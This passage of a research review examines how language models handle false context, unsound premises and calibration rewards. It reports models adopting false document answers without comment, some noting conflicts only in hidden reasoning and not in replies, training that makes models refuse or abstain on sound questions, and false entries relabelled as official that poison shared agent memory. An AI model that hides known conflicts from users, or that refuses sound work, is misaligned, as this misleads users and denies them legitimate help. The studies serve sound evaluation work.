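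Calibration training might not stop a model from confidently repeating a false answer from its context. If every passage in training is true, an answer stated plainly in a passage will nearly always be right, and the model earns the most reward by giving it with high confidence. The model would then be well calibrated in training but badly overconfident when a passage is false. This is an inference from how the reward works, not a measured result.

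### Does confidence beforehand predict resistance?

Wu, Wu and Zou also altered the answers in their documents. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the six models tested, all of which are now old.

For the models whose token probabilities were available, confidence in the original answer predicted resistance to the document. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that confidence, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, a completely confident model would follow the document only 45 percentage points less often than one with no confidence.

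The size of the error also affected whether the model accepted it. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, was 20 mg, and the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure but kept 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Wu, Wu and Zou then tried using confidence to choose between answers. They asked each question with and without the document and kept the answer with the higher token probability. This worked better when they converted each probability to a percentile, ranking answers given with a document separately from those given without one, because the probabilities of answers given with a document were crowded near the top of the scale. On a set of cases where only the model was right in half and only the document was right in the other half, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed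 the document in 10.7% of cases, down from 30.4%, but wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

This is one way better confidence could help against false documents. However, the comparison needs an answer the model gave before it read the document, and software outside the model makes the choice. None of the models had calibration training, so the size of any further gain is unknown.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer on the third of questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia views, and on the third whose subjects had the most.

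| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, well-known subjects | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
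| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the false sentence appeared without the model's own answer, only Llama resisted it much more often on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. The other models, except Gemini, showed a large difference only when their own answer was already in the conversation. A model may therefore have to retrieve what it knows before that knowledge can help it resist a false statement.

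Page views are only a rough guide to what a model knows, and the models answered just 40% to 62% of these questions correctly unaided. In a version where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, Jeripity Venkata also split the questions by whether that answer was correct. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had got wrong, so knowing the answer gave it essentially no protection. Only Llama showed a clear difference, following the false sentence on 56.6% and 83.0% respectively.

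The instructions had a larger effect than either fame or knowledge. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it 6% to 12% of the time, while Llama and DeepSeek still did so 51% and 71% of the time. Most of the models had the knowledge but did not use it by default. In ordinary use, the warning would also discourage models from accepting corrections from accurate documents, which this experiment did not include.

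*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined stated confidence, which is closer to what RLCR trains. Eight models read a false sentence, reasoned about it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer. On obscure subjects, the ratings weakly predicted whether a model would follow the sentence. They also correlated with whether the model had known the fact beforehand, but accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

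For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the relationship between confidence and following the sentence reversed when the instructions changed, and the overall correlation was close to zero. A high rating can reflect confidence in the document or in the model's own memory, and the rating alone doesn't show which. The model also gave these ratings after reading the sentence, so the study doesn't test whether confidence stated beforehand predicts resistance.

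### What models notice and what they tell the user

A model that can't tell which source is right can still tell the user that the sources disagree. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often models report such disagreement when they know the correct answer. They selected 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that each of the five models they tested answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question. In the first experiment, which also used two existing benchmarks, the models had to choose an option and justify it in a few sentences.

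The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, a benchmark with openly counterfactual claims. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of replies flagged it. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models warned users about them least often.

The researchers also compared the replies with the reasoning the models wrote beforehand. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their replies. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so many users would never see these warnings. Claude Sonnet 5 raised the conflict far more often in its replies than in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often overall.

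Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer in replies that flagged the conflict. This doesn't show that flagging caused the resistance, because rejecting the document could itself lead a model to mention the conflict. In most failures, the model adopted the false answer without comment. In a smaller group of failures, most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model pointed out the conflict but still gave the false answer.

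In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the documents into realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Higher stakes made little difference to how often they flagged a conflict. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet more often refused. The models sometimes also flagged documents that supported the correct answer, though far less often. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because the generated documents could contain other mistakes.

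Luo and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their models reliably knew the answers, so a well-calibrated model should have been confident in them before reading the documents. Making that initial confidence more accurate would have done little to prevent these failures unless it also changed how the model used the document. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, found a similar failure in 11 models that read images. After one misleading message from a user, average accuracy fell to 51.7% on questions that every model had answered correctly.

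### Missing information and invented information

Calibration training may instead encourage a model to check whether it has enough information to answer. When RLCR training leaves out paragraphs, it rewards the model for lowering its confidence if it lacks a fact it needs. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows why this check can fail when false information takes the place of the missing fact.

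Madiraju took arithmetic word problems and added a final question that the problem did not give enough information to answer. In one version of a problem, the question was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" The model replied that it could not determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. In the other version, the question said that Jones sold each item for $3. The model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price appeared nowhere in the problem.

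The table shows results for 150 such pairs in which the added premise was about a person in the problem. A reply could both flag the problem and give an answer.

| Model | Flagged as unanswerable: irrelevant premise | Flagged as unanswerable: usable premise | Answered anyway: irrelevant premise | Answered anyway: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
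| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

With a matching set about people not in the problem included, a usable premise reduced flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points. The reduction was smaller in the larger model of each family but did not disappear.

These premises were unsupported rather than demonstrably false. Madiraju points out that a user may say "suppose the price is $3", and $42 is then a correct conditional answer. Accepting the price is more worrying if it comes from an unreliable search result. In one case, a model also wrote that "the passage states" an invented premise that had appeared only in the question, which is an error even if the question is read as conditional.

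A smaller experiment used values that were actually wrong. Madiraju either deleted or corrupted one intermediate number in a worked solution and had Gemma-4-E2B continue. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% after a corruption. It flagged the corrupted value only 34% of the time, even though it could have checked the number against the problem.

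Training on missing information might not help here, because the model's confidence should again be the probability that the premise is true times the probability that its answer is right if the premise is true. When the price is missing, the second probability is low because the model has little chance of finding the total. An invented price raises that probability to nearly 1, because the multiplication is easy, but doesn't make the premise true. Suppose the model should give a 10% probability to the price being $3 and a 99% probability to its arithmetic being right. Its confidence that the real total is $42 should then be about 10%, but a model that had learned only to check whether it could complete the calculation would state 99%. Training with paragraphs that are sometimes missing but never false does little to teach the model to consider whether the price is true as well.

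Telling a model to check whether a question is sound does not reliably help either. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject, it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. Its accuracy on sound questions also fell, from 60.8% to 39.2%. This test used one prompt on one small model, so other instructions might work better.

### False entries in a shared memory

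Systems of several AI agents often keep a shared memory, where each agent records what it has learned. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents that shared such a memory. A separate model then answered questions using only that memory.

When the memory store held one false entry on the subject and no true one, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5 each repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of cases (553 probes in total). The answering model had no other source, and all the facts were fictional, so it could not have learned the true answers in training. The results therefore show how completely such a system depends on what enters its memory, but not that models ignore knowledge they have.

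The same model abstained in all 1,551 probes where the agents' entries had never reached the store. It could recognize that it had no information, but this did not help once the store contained a false entry. Calibration could offer only limited protection here. If 10% of such entries were false and nothing distinguished them from the true ones, the model could at best state 90% confidence in each, including the false ones.

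A true entry alongside a false one protected the model considerably. With one false entry and at least one true one, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 probes and gave both answers in another 46. Counting both kinds of response, Qwen gave the false answer in 60% of its probes and Claude in 16%. The protection weakened as false entries were added, and with three or more beside one true entry, the model gave only a false answer 42% of the time.

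The pattern is similar for retrieved documents. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models changed their answers less often, and needed more evidence to change them, when they started with documents on both sides. In *ClashEval*, when GPT-4o's own answer was right and a document's was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 58.2% of the time. Adding four related documents reduced this to 38.3%, but GPT-4o also followed correct documents slightly less often (86.8% instead of 90.3%).

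Li and colleagues also tried to keep false entries out of the store. The most effective practical rule admitted a claim only if its source was labelled as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. Under this rule, the model repeated a falsehood in 6% to 9% of all probes, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer. But the rule depended on the labels being accurate. When the researchers reworded a false claim and labelled its source as an official register, the answering model repeated the claim 70% of the time.

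## What changes when training includes false claims?

RLCR's training questions almost always have sound premises, so the model never earns a reward for rejecting a false one. Researchers can change this by adding defective questions or false claims to the training set. They can then reward the model for abstaining or for explaining what is wrong, or score the probability it gives that a stated claim is true. GracefulRL also rewards abstention, but for sound questions that are too hard for the model. Nobody could answer the questions below as asked.

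### Abstain-R1: abstaining and explaining why

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for both abstaining and explaining. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which had no answer. For example, one unanswerable problem was to find x² + y when y was not defined.

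| Reply | Reward if the problem is answerable | Reward if it is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A second model decides whether the explanation matches a reference.

This reward treats doubt very differently from a calibration reward. On an answerable problem, even a wrong answer earns more than admitting ignorance. Suppose the model is sure it could explain the defect if there were one. If it has no chance of solving an answerable version, abstaining earns more on average only when the problem is more than 50% likely to be defective. If it is sure to solve an answerable version, the threshold rises to 67%. "I don't know" therefore comes to mean "this question has no answer", and the model's doubt about its own ability has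 little effect on whether it abstains.

The main test, Abstain-Test, takes its questions from the same collections as the worked examples. The table shows what each part of the training contributes.

| Version of the model | Correct on answerable questions | "I don't know" to answerable questions | "I don't know" to unanswerable questions | Abstained with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
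| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
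| Full Abstain-R1 training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

When training included no unanswerable questions, the model abstained on even fewer of them than it had before training. Adding them let the model learn to abstain through the reward alone, but it needed the worked examples to learn to explain why. Rewarding explanations raised the rate of correct ones by only about 5 percentage points. A prompt with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, also produced much of the behaviour without any training.

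Training that included unanswerable questions raised accuracy on answerable ones from 48.8% to 57.2%, which Liang and colleagues describe as preserving performance. Accuracy reached 67.5% when the training left out unanswerable questions, so including them lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

The researchers also tested the model on two benchmarks it had not seen in training. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while needless abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. Most of the gain came from the part of the test about popular facts. On SelfAware, abstention rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the researchers did not report how the model handled the answerable questions.

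Neither benchmark clearly tests how a model handles false premises. FalseQA and (QA)² would come closer, but the worked examples included questions from both, so a good score on them would reflect direct training rather than transfer.

### ACA-RL: asking for the missing premise

An abstention can be less useful than a question. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore reward five kinds of reply to a problem that lacks a necessary premise:

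| Reply | Reward in training | Score in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a formula in terms of the unknown quantity | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silently invents the premise and answers | −1.0 | 0 |

ACA-RL starts from ordinary mathematics problems. A language model maps how each condition leads to the solution, removes a needed condition or makes it vague, and rewrites the problem so that it still reads naturally. In one original problem, a contestant gains 5 points for each correct answer and loses 2 for each wrong one. The altered version omits the amounts, stating only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, but the solver must still find how many answers were correct. About 30% of the training problems had a missing or vague condition.

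The table compares ACA-RL with two other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The researchers built MPB, a set of 274 problems with missing premises, and kept it out of training. UMWP and SUM come from other groups, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain ordinary problems.

| Reward | MPB | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to complete problems only | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 93.9% | 93.4% |
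| Correct answers, or "I don't know" when a premise is missing | 48.7 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| ACA-RL | 51.7 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 91.5% | 92.6% |

A model that always abstained would score 50 on the first three tests, so ACA-RL's advantage is modest. The scores also depend on a ranking of replies that Tong and colleagues used in both training and testing. They acknowledge this and recommend checking the result with other scoring methods.

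Part of the difference between ACA-RL and the model trained on complete problems is due to the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if unsure, the model trained on complete problems often abstained, scoring 74.1% on abstention in UMWP compared with 91.3% for ACA-RL.

ACA-RL's accuracy on ordinary problems fell by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH-500, and the size of the drop depends on the training mix. In shorter runs, raising the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% increased the MPB score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%. The main results don't show how much of the loss came from the model wrongly treating complete problems as incomplete.

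### A missing premise is not a false one

The altered contest problem contains no false statement. The model only has to notice that it can't finish the calculation and ask how many points each answer is worth. The question about the year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity seems complete, and the model can find a year. It has to reject the claim that the prize was for relativity rather than ask for more information.

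The best reply to a question with missing information can therefore be wrong for a question with a false premise. A conditional answer is useful when a price or a score is unknown, but "If Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, it was in 1921" would leave the user's mistake in place. A habit of looking for missing information also may not help when false information has been supplied instead, as with the invented prices in Madiraju's experiments.

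Another problem is that Abstain-R1's required format puts "I don't know" before the explanation. One of its test questions is "Which one can we get from an apple tree? Banana or orange?" Other models answered "apple", which Liang and colleagues count as failing to confront the contradiction. Abstain-R1 replied "I don't know" and explained that neither option fits. Its explanation is clearer, but "I don't know" is inaccurate because the model can identify what grows on an apple tree. A reward for premise correction should let the model correct the user without claiming ignorance.

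### Training a model to judge evidence

In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a model to recognize when evidence does not support a causal claim. Each test prompt presented a claim based on a statistically flawed analysis, such as one that looked only at the cases that survived, and told the model to act on that analysis. A good response refused to treat the claim as established. Such a claim may still be true, so this tests whether the model can judge evidence rather than whether it can detect falsehoods.

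The study has four arms. The baseline is Qwen2.5-14B as released, and the second arm is a general reasoning model of the same size. The trained arm learned from 1,063 worked examples and then from a reward that included a penalty for refusing sound claims. The placebo arm went through the same procedure, but its worked examples paired each claim with an answer meant for a different claim.

| Arm | Correct refusals when told to act | Correct refusals when asked to evaluate the claim | False refusals of sound claims |
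|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning model | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

The last column covers 281 sound claims used as controls, or 270 for the reasoning model because the judge failed on 11. The trained model wrongly refused three sound claims and refused far more of the flawed claims than the baseline did, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain its score. The placebo model wrongly refused nearly all the sound claims, which suggests that practice at refusing doesn't help unless the examples show when refusal is right.

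The baseline's results also show that it could already recognize many of the flawed claims it failed to reject. It rejected most of them when asked to evaluate them but only a quarter when told to act, and training removed that difference.

However, the evidence is much weaker than a 100% score suggests. Each arm's score when told to act rests on 40 responses from repeated runs of eight task templates. The training examples came from the same families of tasks, and Yin reports no check for overlap between individual training and test items. Only five of the 281 sound claims were explicitly held out from the material used to build the training set. All four arms almost never checked a number or a calculation, so the trained model may have learned to recognize familiar kinds of flaws.

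Models also produced the ratings. Two model sessions, whose exact versions Yin did not record, agreed on all the responses to instructions to act. An automatic judge produced the false-refusal figures, but it was unreliable on related material. It marked 56.2% of the placebo's responses to flawed claims as correct, while the model sessions marked 5% as correct. The sessions rechecked 18 of the trained model's responses to sound claims, including the three apparent errors, and found at most one false refusal. This supports a low false-refusal rate for the trained model but doesn't verify the placebo's 91.1%.

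The study also does not show that the reward was necessary. The worked examples alone brought correct refusals to 100%, so reinforcement learning could not raise them further on this test.

### A Brier reward for true, false and undecidable claims

Abstain-R1, ACA-RL and Yin's method all reward replies. A scoring rule can instead reward the judgement itself. The simplest version scores one probability, that the claim is true, but 50% could then mean that the model doesn't know or that the available evidence can't settle the matter. A model can separate these by giving three probabilities that add up to 1. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gives the form of the Brier score that covers such cases, and its negative can serve as the reward:

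reward = −[(p_true − 1[true])² + (p_false − 1[false])² + (p_undecidable − 1[undecidable])²]

The term 1[true] is 1 if the claim's label is "true" and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms work the same way. The table gives three examples.

| Probabilities for true, false and undecidable | Reward if true | Reward if false | Reward if undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | −1.715 | −0.015 | −1.715 |
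| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | −1.715 | −1.715 | −0.015 |

The first row suits "Einstein received the Nobel Prize for relativity". The second suits a claim whose answer is known but which the model has never learned, and the third suits a claim that the evidence leaves open. A model that doesn't know the answers can't score well by calling every difficult claim undecidable, because it is penalized heavily whenever the label is "true" or "false". In the labels, too, "undecidable" must mean that the evidence leaves the claim open, not that the model doesn't know the answer.

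Rewarding only the right label would not teach these probabilities. *SanSi* (2026) explains that the average reward would then be the probability the model puts on the right option, so the model would do best by putting all its probability on the most likely one. The paper corrects this by subtracting the stated probability from the reward, which makes training follow the Brier score. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Decision Models* that developers can also skip reinforcement learning and train directly on the scoring rule when the labels are known. Both papers concern models that return probabilities over a supplied list of options instead of writing text.

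The closest examples of this kind of training come from forecasting. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives a model a question about a future event, asks for the probability that it will happen, and uses the negative Brier score as the reward. In one version, a missing forecast receives a penalty of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scoring rules for this kind of training. Models trained with the Brier score best separated events that happened from events that didn't, while those trained with the logarithmic score were best calibrated. The logarithmic score is less risky here than in RLCR, because the model can't improve its score by choosing an easier claim.

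Even when the reward is sound, the training algorithm can leave a model poorly calibrated. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares the rewards for several responses to the same question and usually divides the differences by the spread of those rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division can weaken the correction for overconfident predictions. In an experiment with artificial data, the calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

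Even a model trained to judge claims well may not correct the false ones in its answers. GPT-4o often accepted falsehoods in loaded questions that it could identify when asked directly. A system would therefore also need a rule, or a further reward, for turning its estimate of whether a claim is true into a correction.

### Scoring rules in fact verification

Fact verification already uses suitable labels, which record whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. But a limited search found no peer-reviewed study that trained a language model on such claims with a scoring-rule reward. *Veri-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on this task, but it mainly rewards the correct label and the right evidence.

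The closest experiment is on the personal research blog of a developer who publishes as pranavc28. The developer trained gpt-oss-20b to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and to state its confidence in the label. The reward was 2 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, with a Brier penalty of at most 0.25 and several smaller terms. The model also lost 2 points if it claimed a lack of information when evidence existed. The Brier term scores only the model's confidence in the label it chose. A 60% confidence in "refuted" doesn't show how the other 40% divides between "supported" and "not enough information".

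Training on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, raised accuracy on other FEVER claims from 66.0% to 72.4%. Training on a mixture of three datasets raised it to 79.7%. Neither run improved accuracy on VitaminC or ClimateFEVER, even though the mixture included 340 claims from each. Confidence also did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and its AUROC on FEVER stayed below 0.5 in both runs. The gains on FEVER are not evidence that scoring confidence helps, because the experiment had no version without the Brier penalty, and the penalty was small compared with the 3-point difference between right and wrong labels.

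A scoring rule also can't supply missing knowledge. One of Brom's tests used LIAR2, a set of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. Brom fine-tuned a small model that its developer had trained partly with scoring rules. With enough labels, the model matched a commercial one in other subjects, but on LIAR2 it fell short with every number of labels tested. Brom attributes this to limits in the input, since a reward can't extract evidence that the input doesn't contain.

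### Better discrimination or blanket suspicion?

The table shows how often models rejected or abstained on flawed and sound items, before and after training.

| Test | Rejected or abstained on flawed items | Rejected or abstained on sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1, mathematics | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% |
| Abstain-R1, fact-checking | 12.0% → 73.0% | 47.0% → 50.0% |
| Abstain-R1, world knowledge | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39.0% |
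| Yin's evidence test | 25% → 100% | 8.9% → 1.1% |

The results are best where the test resembles the training. Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning was in mathematics, and there it became much better at telling sound questions from unsound ones. It also improved at this in fact-checking, but still abstained on half the sound questions. In world knowledge, its abstentions on sound questions nearly doubled. Some of these abstentions may be admissions of ignorance, and others may wrongly fault the question. Liang and colleagues do not report the explanations that came with them, so the proportion of each is unknown.

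Models can correct false premises often without frequently challenging true ones. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of models that read images, the models wrongly corrected about 1% of true premises on average, including models that often corrected false ones. But Wagner found that telling models to check premises made them dispute many sound ones too. Rewarding only successful objections could have the same effect. Removing Abstain-R1's penalty for needless abstention produced the highest abstention rate on unanswerable questions, but the model also said "I don't know" to 36.2% of the answerable ones.

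The opposite bias can occur when true statements dominate the reward. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a model trained to judge whether individual sentences are correct. The model got steadily better at identifying incorrect sentences only when the reward gave them extra weight, and it got worse in the other versions. The experiment supports explicitly including false claims in the reward, though true ones are also needed.

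A Brier reward discourages a model from doubting every claim if the training set is balanced between true and false claims. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) explains that the score separates into reliability, which measures calibration error, and resolution, which measures how far a model's probabilities usefully depart from the average. Suppose half the claims are true and the model gives only the probability that each one is true. Answering 50% every time brings an average penalty of 0.25, and answering 20% every time brings 0.34. The penalty falls to 0.09 for a model that gives half the claims 90% and the other half 10%, if those probabilities are calibrated. But if 80% of the training claims were false, answering 20% every time would be perfectly calibrated, and it would be the best strategy for a model that couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

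Training on equal numbers of true and false claims creates a different problem when false claims are rarer in use. The model will dispute many claims that are probably true unless developers adjust its probabilities for the lower rate of false claims. Suppose it correctly learns in training to give a certain kind of claim a 30% chance of being true. If only a quarter of the claims it later receives are false, as with the premises in Yu and colleagues' Reddit questions, the same evidence implies a 56% chance. If only 5% are false, it implies an 89% chance.
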